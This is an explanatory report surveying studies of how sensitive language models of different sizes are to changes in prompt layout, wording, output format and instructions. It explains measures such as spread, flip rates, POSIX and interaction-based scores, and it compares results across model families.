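# Do weaker language models suffer more than stronger ones when the format or the instructions of a prompt change?

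## The question and the measures used to answer it

A large language model is a program that continues a text. People set it a task by writing a prompt, the text it reads before it produces its own. They can write the same task in many ways, such as with lettered or numbered options, with or without a greeting, and with or without typing errors. A careful human reader would give the same answer each time, but a language model often does not. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model reads the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", followed by the word "Answers" and four options lettered A to D, which are chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. It picks B, dogs. When the word is "ANSWERS" instead and nothing else differs, the same model picks A, chickens.

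A *perturbation* is a change to a prompt's format or instructions that leaves the task and its correct answer the same. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's answers or scores change under perturbation. Asking whether weaker models are more sensitive than stronger ones involves two questions: whether they change their answers more often, and whether they lose more correct answers as a result. The two can have different answers, because a model that is mostly guessing can keep switching between wrong answers without changing its score.

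### Four kinds of change

The mildest changes affect only layout and spacing. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar for these changes. Each field of a prompt consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. The grammar varies separators, spaces, capitalization and list numbering but keeps the words the same. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) similarly varies the layout of questions about images. It combines four sets of option labels, four ways to punctuate a label and three ways to divide the options, which gives 48 layouts of one question. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the character that separates the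 worked examples at the start of a prompt, and tests 30 different characters.

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave small models medical exam questions with prompts in five styles. One question asks where in the body the blood has the least oxygen before and after exercise. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, answered correctly (the coronary sinus) when the instruction was in formal clinical language, in plain language, or cut to a few words. It wrongly chose the inferior vena cava under the baseline instruction and when told to answer as a physician sitting a licensing exam.

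It is harder to be sure that the task has stayed the same when the wording changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) injects typos, splits and merges words, and paraphrases whole questions. It accepts a change if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. A language model judged 2,400 questions altered in the four riskiest ways and found five failures. Breaking up a phrase such as "greater than" can cause this kind of failure.

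A prompt may also require the answer to be in a particular format. Programmers often ask for JSON, a plain-text format that stores information in labelled fields so that another program can read it. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) compared JSON with XML, CSV and other formats, and treated these separately from small changes such as an added space or a closing "Thank you". Requiring a format doesn't change the question, but the model has to follow the format as well as answer.

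Finally, a prompt can carry more instructions. For example, a request for a summary may also ask for fewer than 100 words, a title in capitals and no direct quotations. Strictly speaking, this is a harder task rather than a perturbation, because each instruction adds a condition that the output must meet, and following ten instructions perfectly is harder than following one. This report includes it because people also suspect that weaker models will fail sooner as instructions are added.

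There is no reason to expect the same answer for all four kinds of change. Layout acts partly through *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model reads as units. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, that splits "(A)" into "(A" and ")". The letter A on its own, which the model has to output, then never appears as a token in its input. Models of different sizes from one developer usually share a tokenizer, so a larger model gets the same tokens. A typing error damages information that a model can restore from context, and one would expect a stronger model to restore more of it. An output format or extra instructions add demands to the task, and how much they lower a model's performance may well depend on how hard the task already is for it.

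The difference also appears in measurements. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, lost up to 21.6 percentage points when they padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, and nothing when they paraphrased the question. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost at most 0.8 points to padding and 5.7 to paraphrase, so the small model would seem more robust than GPT-5 in a test that used only paraphrases.

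### What counts as a weaker model

*Capability*, meaning how well a model does on tasks in general, can't be measured directly, so studies use one of three stand-ins. The most common is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, compared within a *model family*. A family is a set of models of different sizes or tiers that one developer trains in a similar way and releases under one name, such as Llama 2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Comparing models within a family holds much of the training constant, but not all of it. For example, Hariprasad notes that Meta made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by pruning a larger model and training the result to imitate bigger ones, so it differs from them in more than size.

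Accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, allows comparison of models from different developers. But changing a prompt's format or instructions also changes the score used to rank the models. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 prompt layouts on Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model from Alibaba, and the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of them. A change in punctuation can therefore change which version counts as weaker.

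The third stand-in is the release tier. Developers of commercial models often don't disclose parameter counts, and they sell cheaper versions under names like "mini" and "nano", so a researcher can only assume that the cheaper model is weaker. That assumption is usually safe within one product line, but it doesn't apply to models from different companies.

Ranking models by size can give the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy. Before any perturbation, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 75.7% over the six multiple-choice benchmarks that Romanou and colleagues used, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 averaged 66.4%. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, also scored below the Qwen model, at 74.0%. Comparisons within a family are therefore better evidence on size, since pooling models across families mixes the effect of size with everything else that developers do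 differently.

### Measures of sensitivity

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions, which testers score in one of two ways. In the first, which *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes, the tester takes the option letter that the model rates most probable as its next token. In the second, the model writes a response and the tester searches it for a letter. The first method always gives one of the permitted letters, but the second can give an *invalid answer*, a response that is cut off, malformed or irrelevant to the question. Some testers also use *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

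Suppose that a model answers five questions in four formats, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The *spread*, which Sclar and colleagues introduced as a measure of sensitivity to format, is the best score minus the worst score of one model over a set of formats:

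80 − 40 = 40 percentage points.

The *standard deviation* over formats is the typical distance of a format's score from the mean, here 60%:

√((20² + 0² + 0² + 20²) / 4) ≈ 14 percentage points.

Spread depends only on the best and worst formats, and trying more formats can widen it but never narrow it, so Sclar and colleagues, who sampled ten formats per task, call their figures a lower bound. Standard deviation uses every format, and one very bad format changes it much less. Su and colleagues report both measures for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a general-knowledge benchmark. The mean score was 69%, with a spread of about 46 points and a standard deviation of 8.8. The score fell to 33% when a question mark separated the examples, and a reader who saw only the spread might think such a low score was typical. *Promptception* (2025), which tests models on images, ranks their sensitivity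 by standard deviation rather than spread.

Both measures start from the average score in each format, and averages can hide changes that run in opposite directions. A *flip* is a test item that a model gets right under one format and wrong under another. Between formats 2 and 3 in the table, accuracy is 60% both times, yet questions 3 and 4 have changed places:

2 flips / 5 questions = 40%.

Opposite changes partly cancelled each other out in *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult patient cases. It compared seven models on six cases, each posed both as multiple choice and as an open question. When the question became open, ten of the 42 verdicts changed from fail to pass and six changed from pass to fail. The total number of passes rose by only four, from 8 to 12, although 16 verdicts had changed.

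A flip count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Salinas and Morstatter count every changed prediction, whether right or wrong. Hariprasad's consistency score is the share of the five prompt styles that produce the model's most frequent answer. For Phi-3 Mini on the oxygen question, that share is 3/5, or 0.6. Neither figure measures correctness. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 questions from one medical exam, so its consistency score on each of those 77 was perfect.

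The *brittleness share* comes from Romanou and colleagues and needs slightly more work. It is the part of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from perturbation and not from the difficulty of the items. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the variance of a table like the one above into two parts:

total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within a question.

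The part between questions reflects difficulty, since some questions are easy for the model in every format and some are hard in every format. The part within a question reflects the prompt. For a quantity that is always 0 or 1 and has mean *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The whole table has a mean of 0.6 and so a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Questions 3 and 4, each right half the time, have a variance of 0.25 within themselves, and the other three have none, which makes the average within a question (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.10. The brittleness share is then

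0.10 / 0.24 ≈ 42%,

and the remaining 0.14 of variance is difficulty. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the within-question parts and divide by the sum of the totals. They ran each prompt once. Some models would answer differently if asked the identical thing twice, and that randomness ends up in the within-question part, so the authors treat it as an upper bound on what the prompt itself contributes. The share is also a ratio, and can go up because difficulty has stopped separating the questions, with the answers no less stable than before.

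Researchers disagree about which of these measures is right. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to ignore phrasing, Sadrieh (2026) argues for using variance within each item rather than the score of the worst prompt, because one phrasing is seldom best or worst for every item. On average, 54% of the variability that the thesis measured for individual items came from particular phrasings affecting particular items differently, and a format's average score mostly hides this effect.

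### Two expectations

The first view is that larger models rely less on surface features. Salinas and Morstatter reason that a model with fewer parameters should rely more on spurious correlations, which are accidental regularities in its training text unrelated to the task, so a stray greeting or space should affect its output more. On this view, sensitivity is a sign of a weak model and should decrease as models improve. Qin and colleagues, who studied the internal responses of open models, list greater size among the factors that reduce sensitivity.

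On the rival view, sensitivity is a separate property that scale does not remove. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that it persisted in larger models, and Romanou and colleagues, who tested much newer models, conclude that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone". Hariprasad found that consistency and accuracy were largely independent across small models. Besides the shared tokenizer, another possible explanation is training. *Promptception* suggests that closed commercial models react more to phrasing because their developers have trained them to follow instructions strictly. If so, some of the qualities that make a model useful would also make it sensitive.

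The two views conflict less often than their supporters' summaries suggest. Sensitivity can shrink as models grow and still be present in large ones. If changing a separator affects a 70-billion-parameter model's score, it may still affect it less than the score of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. The decline may also stop early. *Promptception* reports high sensitivity at 1 billion parameters and similar, lower levels at 8 and 38 billion. Families can also differ. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the range of scores across layouts narrowed with size in Qwen2.5-VL but widened in Google's Gemma 3. Deciding between the two views requires testing the same prompt changes on the same items at several sizes within one family, then repeating the test in another.

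## Changing separators, spacing and case: FormatSpread and the studies that followed

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues released FormatSpread, a program that estimates how much a model's score on a task can change when only the prompt's layout varies. It takes the task's original format, generates equivalent ones, and searches them for the best and the worst. Later researchers reused its grammar of formats and got conflicting results on model size.

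### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst format

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same order with the same descriptors, as with "Passage: … Answer: …" and "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". The grammar has four ways to capitalize a descriptor and six ways to number a list of options, including letters and Roman numerals. Other rules keep the results natural. For example, two separators that match in the original format have to change together. When the options change from A and B to I and II, the program also changes the labels in the instruction so that they still match the options.

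Testing every format on every question would take too much computation. Improving a format step by step is not an easy shortcut, because accuracy follows no steady trend across small changes. Sclar and colleagues looked at chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change. Accuracy moved steadily in one direction in 32 to 34% of chains, compared with the 33% expected from a random order.

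FormatSpread instead treats the problem like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and a correct answer is a payout. The search works as follows:

1. The program samples a set of formats, such as 320. It gives each one a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, centred on the accuracy of the original format.
2. It draws one random number from each distribution and tests the format with the highest number on a small batch of new questions.
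3. It updates that format's distribution. If the model gets 14 of 20 questions right, the distribution moves towards 70% and becomes narrower.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half the budget, then spends the other half looking for the worst format in the same way.

This method, Thompson sampling, uses most of its questions on formats that could be the best or the worst. With 320 formats and a limit of 51,200 answers, its estimate came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, while dividing the questions equally among the formats came within 4 points.

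The tests used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. In 19 tasks the model chose from listed options, and in the other 34 it classified a text. Each prompt contained one or five worked examples. The models were Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5, and two versions of Falcon-7B, one of which had extra training to follow instructions.

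### Typical spreads and the 76-point spread

The best-known result, a spread of 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, comes from a single task. Over all tasks, with ten formats each, the median spread was 7.5 points. Large effects weren't rare, though, since a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting.

In one of the worst cases, the model had to decide whether the stereotype in a short passage was about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Guessing at random among the four labels would score about 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

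These figures come from the more lenient scoring rule, which takes the most probable permitted answer as the model's answer. Sclar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, in which the start of the model's written answer has to match the correct answer. Median spreads then ranged from 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. Invalid answers explain part of the increase, because some formats lowered the score mainly by causing the model to stop giving permitted answers. With one worked example in the prompt, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was 0.94 for Falcon-7B and 0.70 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

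### Llama 2 at three sizes

Sclar and colleagues plotted each task's spread in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 against its spread in the larger versions. They concluded that significant spread exists "regardless of increased model size". But the plots don't give a typical spread for each size, so they don't show whether spread shrinks as models get larger.

The 70-billion-parameter version has a median spread of 17.1 points, with a maximum of 87.6, in the larger search over 320 formats. This median isn't comparable with the overall median of 7.5, because the larger search tried far more formats. Even going from 10 formats to 20 should widen the spread by 5 points or more in about 17% of tasks, so the higher median doesn't show that the biggest model is the most sensitive.

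GPT-3.5 had a median spread of only 6.4 points in the same search, even though the researchers had to use the stricter scoring rule for it. On the stereotype task, it scored between 80% and 85%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored between 4% and 84%. GPT-3.5 comes from a different developer, so its steadier scores could be due to training rather than size.

The choice of format can reverse a comparison between model sizes. If one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least 2 points in another. The better formats also often differ between models. When one format beat another on the 7-billion-parameter model, it also beat it on the 13-billion-parameter model only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Testing two models on one original and one altered prompt would therefore reveal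 little about which is more sensitive, because the alteration may happen to suit one of them.

### Measuring changes in probability

Accuracy misses some of what a format does, since a model can become much less sure of an answer and still give it. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index based on probabilities instead. Take N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and the model's response to each, y₁ to y_N. For each pair of versions, the index compares how probable a response is under its own prompt and under the other one:

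ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

Here Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ, and dividing by it makes long and short responses comparable. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 under the prompt that produced it and 0.4 under another, the pair contributes |log 0.5| ≈ 0.69, using natural logarithms. A model whose probabilities stay the same across prompts scores zero, even if all its answers are wrong. The index for a dataset is the average of ψ over its questions.

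Chatterjee and colleagues used the FormatSpread grammar to write 20 alternative layouts and compared two sizes each of Llama 2 and OLMo, an open model. They tested the models on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and Alpaca (a set of open-ended requests). The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Models | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Alpaca |
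|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B → 7B | 0.90 → 1.67 | 1.02 → 1.03 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Llama 2, 7B → 13B | 1.12 → 1.16 | 0.73 → 0.85 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B → 13B | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.16 → 0.13 |

The only large change is OLMo's increase on MMLU, and part of that may come from the index itself. A small model that is close to guessing gives all four options similar probabilities, so a change of layout has little room to move them. If a larger model strongly prefers one option, that option's probability can drop further, so the model would score as more sensitive partly because it is more confident.

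Adding one worked example to the MMLU prompts also cut the index for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.51. But the spreads that Sclar and colleagues found all come from prompts with at least one example, so examples reduce the effect of layout without removing it.

Whether the larger model is more sensitive also depends on the kind of change. On MMLU, the larger Llama 2 base model was less sensitive than the smaller one to typing errors (0.06 against 0.08) and paraphrase (0.09 against 0.16), but layout affected both about equally. The larger OLMo model was more sensitive than the smaller one to all three.

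### Greetings, tips and output formats

The clearest evidence for the view that larger models are steadier comes from Salinas and Morstatter, who tested all three sizes of Llama 2 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on 11,000 items from 11 tasks. They observed that the models seemed to become more robust as the number of parameters increased, and the overall accuracies support this for small changes. Their baseline prompt asked for the answer as a Python list, and five variants added a greeting or a "Thank you" or turned the question into a command. Across these six prompts, the spread in overall accuracy was 9.7 points for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 3.3 with 13 billion and 2.4 with 70 billion, compared with 0.6 for ChatGPT.

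Promising a tip had an even stronger effect on the smallest version. Its accuracy rose from 41.8% to 52.6% with a promised tip of $10 and fell to 35.3% when the prompt said there would be no tip. ChatGPT's accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 78.3% whatever the prompt said about tips. But guessing among the permitted answers would score about 42% on these tasks, so the smallest version's swings may have more to do with invalid answers, or with favoring some answers over others, than with changes in what it knew.

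The same table shows the opposite for output formats. Across six versions of the prompt, which asked for a Python list, JSON, XML, CSV, YAML or no particular format, the spread in accuracy was 4.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 4.0 at 13 billion and 12.6 at 70 billion. The largest Llama 2 had more correct answers to lose, and it scored 68.8% with JSON but 56.2% with XML.

A model's answers can also change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. Adding one space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 predictions but moved its accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

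### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, changed the layout of the whole prompt. They wrote the same instructions and examples as plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON, and gave them to two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sizes of these models are not known, so the study can only compare them by release tier.

They concluded that larger models are more robust, and most of their results support this. The gap between the best and worst format was smaller for GPT-4 Turbo than for GPT-3.5 on five of seven tests. On writing Python programs, for example, the gap was 3.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 19.6 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the larger gap on the other two tests, both of which involved translating code. On translating C# to Java, its gap was 15.0 points, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5.

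An older version of GPT-4 gave the worst result in the study. It solved 76% of the Python problems with a plain-text prompt and 22% with a JSON one. In most of the failures, it wrote out its reasoning and stopped without writing any code. GPT-3.5 did best on the same problems with JSON.

Part of GPT-4's advantage comes from the measure that He and colleagues used, which is the average distance of the four scores from their mean, divided by that mean. On MMLU, the average distance was almost the same for both models, at 2.9 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.7 for GPT-4 Turbo. Dividing by their means of 55% and 79% gives 0.052 and 0.034, which makes GPT-4 Turbo look a third less sensitive. The paper also reports values below 0.036 for GPT-4 Turbo on every test, but the model's best and worst scores for translating C# to Java imply a value of at least 0.045.

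The researchers also counted how often two formats produced identical responses. On MMLU, GPT-4's responses were identical more than half the time for every pair of formats, and GPT-3.5's less than half the time. Between Markdown and JSON, only 16% of GPT-3.5's responses were identical. Given its accuracy in each of those formats, it would be right in both about 30% of the time even if its answers were independent, so the count probably treats differences in wording as different responses. The count suggests that GPT-4 was more consistent, but doesn't show how much its actual choices differed between formats.

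### Newer model families

The models in these early studies are now several generations old. In 2025, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues repeated the FormatSpread approach in *When Punctuation Matters*, testing newer open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 52 tasks. They put two worked examples in each prompt and scored every model under both a lenient and a strict rule.

Whether larger models were less sensitive to format depended on how their answers were scored. Under a lenient rule, which took the most probable permitted answer, the standard deviation over formats fell from about 3 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 1.5 in the 9-billion-parameter version. Under a strict rule, which required the model to write the answer and match the expected text exactly, it rose from 14 points to 16. The effect of size also reversed between the two rules in Qwen 2.5,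 while in Llama 3 the standard deviation fell with size under the lenient rule and did not change under the strict one. A likely explanation is that larger models get better at recognizing the right answer in any layout, but not at writing it in exactly the expected form.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested ways to reduce sensitivity to format. One, batch calibration, averages the probability the model gives each label across a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the label's probability on each question. It significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight open models. This suggests that a format often affects answers by making a model favour one label on every question, as seems to have happened in the stereotype task. Fine-tuning the models on prompts in many formats significantly reduced the spread in only one of the eight.

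GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were among the strongest models at the time, were also still sensitive, with spreads that reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. These spreads are well below the extremes for Llama 2, but Su and colleagues' test of GPT-4o showed that a different perturbation can still have a large effect on a strong model.

The opposite trends that Rosenthal and colleagues found with questions about images were similar in size. The range of scores narrowed from 7.1 points to 2.6 in Qwen2.5-VL and widened from 3.9 to 5.9 in Gemma 3.

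### The comparisons side by side

The table below lists the comparisons that have a figure for each size or tier. "Picked" means the lenient scoring rule and "written" means the strict one.

| Models, smaller to larger | Study | What changed | Measure | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, 7B | Chatterjee and colleagues | Layout, MMLU | POSIX index | 0.90 → 1.67 | Rises |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B | Chatterjee and colleagues | Layout, MMLU | POSIX index | 1.12 → 1.16 | About flat |
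| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | Salinas and Morstatter | Greetings, thanks, rewording | Spread | 9.7 → 3.3 → 2.4 | Falls |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | Salinas and Morstatter | Output format | Spread | 4.3 → 4.0 → 12.6 | Rises at 70B |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo | He and colleagues | Format of whole prompt | Spread | Smaller on 5 of 7 tests | Mostly falls |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Seleznyov and colleagues | Layout, picked | Standard deviation | 3 → 1.5 | Falls |
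| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Seleznyov and colleagues | Layout, written | Standard deviation | 14 → 16 | Rises |
| Llama 3 1B, 3B, 8B | Seleznyov and colleagues | Layout, picked | Standard deviation | 4.5 → 4.5 → 3 | Falls |
| Llama 3 1B, 3B, 8B | Seleznyov and colleagues | Layout, written | Standard deviation | 5.5 → 6.5 → 5.5 | Flat |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3B, 7B | Seleznyov and colleagues | Layout, picked | Standard deviation | 4 → 4 → 2 | Falls |
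| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3B, 7B | Seleznyov and colleagues | Layout, written | Standard deviation | 6 → 6 → 7 | Rises slightly |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Rosenthal and colleagues | Layout of image questions | Range of scores | 7.1 → 2.6 | Falls |
| Gemma 3 | Rosenthal and colleagues | Layout of image questions | Range of scores | 3.9 → 5.9 | Rises |

As models get stronger, their sensitivity to layout falls in some of the table's results, rises in others and stays flat in the rest, so the table doesn't support a general rule that weaker models suffer more. The rule holds in all three families that Seleznyov and colleagues tested when the tester picks the answer from the model's probabilities, but it fails when the same models write their own answers to the same tasks, which is how people normally use them. The sizes of these effects also depend partly on how high a model's scores are to begin with.

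## Comparing fifty open models by their internal responses

In a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Qin and colleagues examined how a model combines the words of a question on the way to an answer. The earlier comparisons used the answer itself or its probability. If two prompts ask the same thing, the model should combine the words in much the same way under both. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families and found that larger models within a series generally combine the words more similarly across such prompts.

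### Splitting a score into the effects of word combinations

The method starts from the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct option letter. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and 0.9 gives about 2.2. The researchers hide some of the words behind a placeholder token, record the score, and repeat this for every possible selection of words. They illustrate the idea with the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. The effect of this pair of words is

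I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither),

where v is the score when only the words in brackets are visible. Suppose the score is 2.0 with both words, 0.2 with "green" alone, 0.3 with "hand" alone and 0 with neither. The effect is then 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5, which is what the pair contributes beyond its separate words. Larger combinations follow the same rule, adding and subtracting the scores for every subset of their words:

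I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′), summed over all subsets S′ of S.

Adding the effects of all combinations to the score with every word hidden gives the model's score exactly. This would be true of any function of the words, so it isn't evidence that the model works by combining words in this way. Better evidence is that the largest 3 to 5% of the effects nearly reproduce the model's scores for all the selections of words.

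The full method also separates combinations that need all their words from those that need only one, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a bad review. It chooses the division that leaves the fewest sizeable effects. The scores differ between prompts, so the division can differ too, which may add to the changes the method measures.

### From effects to a sensitivity score

Qin and colleagues wrote five layouts that differ in capital letters, colons and the punctuation after option letters. For each pair of layouts, they rescale the effects so that the largest has size 1, and keep the combinations whose effect is larger than 0.1 under at least one of the two. They then divide the change in each effect by its average size. The average of these ratios is the model's *Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity*, or IPS:

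IPS = average over questions and pairs of layouts of (1/|Ω|) × Σ |I(S) − I′(S)| / ((|I(S)| + |I′(S)|)/2)

I(S) and I′(S) are the rescaled effects of a combination S under the two layouts, and the sum runs over Ω, the set of combinations kept.

In the question about which animal doesn't lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moves the effect of "lay, eggs" from 0.6242 to 0.6076. Its ratio is

0.0166 / 0.6159 ≈ 0.03.

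The effect of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" moves from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which gives

0.5769 / 0.28845 = 2.

Every change of sign scores 2, the highest possible score, because the distance between a positive and a negative number is the sum of their absolute values. An effect that goes from 0.11 to −0.01 therefore scores the same as one that goes from 0.9 to −0.9. An effect that doubles and keeps its sign scores only 0.67.

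This could distort a comparison of sizes if small models had more effects close to zero. But the ranking of the 50 models hardly changed when the researchers varied the threshold of 0.1 between 0.05 and 0.20. The gap between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models grew from 0.32 at the lowest threshold to 0.46 at the highest, so weak effects probably don't explain the trend with size.

### Scores within each series

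On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, scores ranged from 1.268 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to 1.752 for Mistral-7B. Even the lowest score is high, because an effect that keeps its sign would have to grow more than fourfold to produce it.

| Series | Sizes | IPS on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 7B, 13B, 70B | 1.716 → 1.628 → 1.507 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | 1.691 → 1.541 → 1.433 |
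| Qwen2 Instruct | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B | 1.669 → 1.477 → 1.368 → 1.304 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 1.684 → 1.676 → 1.606 → 1.565 → 1.454 → 1.430 → 1.268 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1.668 → 1.639 → 1.484 → 1.499 → 1.425 → 1.406 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 1.739 → 1.629 → 1.631 → 1.623 |

The score falls in 19 of the 21 steps from one model size to the next larger one. One exception, between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, may come from the method, since the researchers used a different placeholder token for each model. In OLMo 2, nearly all of the fall happens between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the score then stays flat up to 32 billion.

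The size comparison leaves out the original OLMo base models, whose scores rise with size instead of falling, from 1.632 at 1 billion parameters to 1.699 at 7 billion. Chatterjee and colleagues, using a different measure, also found the larger OLMo more sensitive to layout, so this exception is probably not an artifact of IPS.

Size predicts scores much less well between families. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 1.477, well below the 1.623 of an OLMo 2 model more than twenty times its size. The placeholder tokens also differ between families, which makes these comparisons less reliable than those within a series.

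### Instruction tuning, experts and worked examples

Size was one of four factors that lowered the score. Another was *instruction tuning*, extra training on examples of instructions and good responses, which lowered it in 14 of 15 pairs of models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, the score fell from 1.578 to 1.368, about as much as it fell between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base models. This conflicts with the suggestion in *Promptception* that such training makes commercial models more sensitive. Tuning doesn't remove the problem, though. Sadrieh cites earlier work in which tuned models still did consistently worse when a valid instruction was worded in a way that hadn't appeared in their training.

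The third factor is the model's design. A *dense* model uses all its parameters to process every token, while a *mixture-of-experts* model contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. It scored 1.580, while dense Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters scored 1.483 and 1.406, respectively. The total number of parameters is therefore a misleading guide to the sensitivity of mixture-of-experts models.

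Qin and colleagues suggest that changing a prompt's layout may send the same question through different experts, but they didn't test this. Two of their four closely matched pairs also come from different model generations, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

Worked examples in the prompt also reduced the score, and most of the drop came with the first example. The prompts with examples also begin with an instruction to reply with a single letter, which the basic layouts lack, so that instruction may account for part of the drop. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why examples help. It reports that prompts describing a task and prompts demonstrating it engage some of the same internal components, and that performance varies with how strongly a prompt activates them. Some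 failures occurred because the model was also representing a competing task.

### Changes behind an unchanged answer

When a new layout changed a model's answer, about half of the sizeable effects changed sign, and only 3 to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. About half would also be expected to change sign if the effects under the two layouts were unrelated and positive and negative effects were equally common.

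In the individual questions that Qin and colleagues examined, 60 to 80% of the sizeable effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half while the answer stayed the same. Since the effects add up to the model's score, large changes can leave the answer unchanged only if they mostly cancel out or if the model favoured its answer by a wide margin. Qin and colleagues see these shifts as instability that ordinary tests miss. But a user who still gets the correct answer is unaffected, so the shifts matter only if they predict errors on other prompts.

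### Do small combinations explain the effect of size?

To explain the four factors, the researchers sorted combinations by their number of words. The question about eggs has 13 words, counting the options, so combinations of one to four words are "low-order", those of five to eight are in the middle, and longer ones are "high-order". Low-order effects are generally the steadiest, though the unstable "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" is one of them. Greater size makes low-order effects steadier still but does little to steady high-order ones, and the same is true of the other three factors. On this account, a larger model treats a phrase such as "lay, eggs" more consistently than a smaller one does, but both combine ten words at once erratically.

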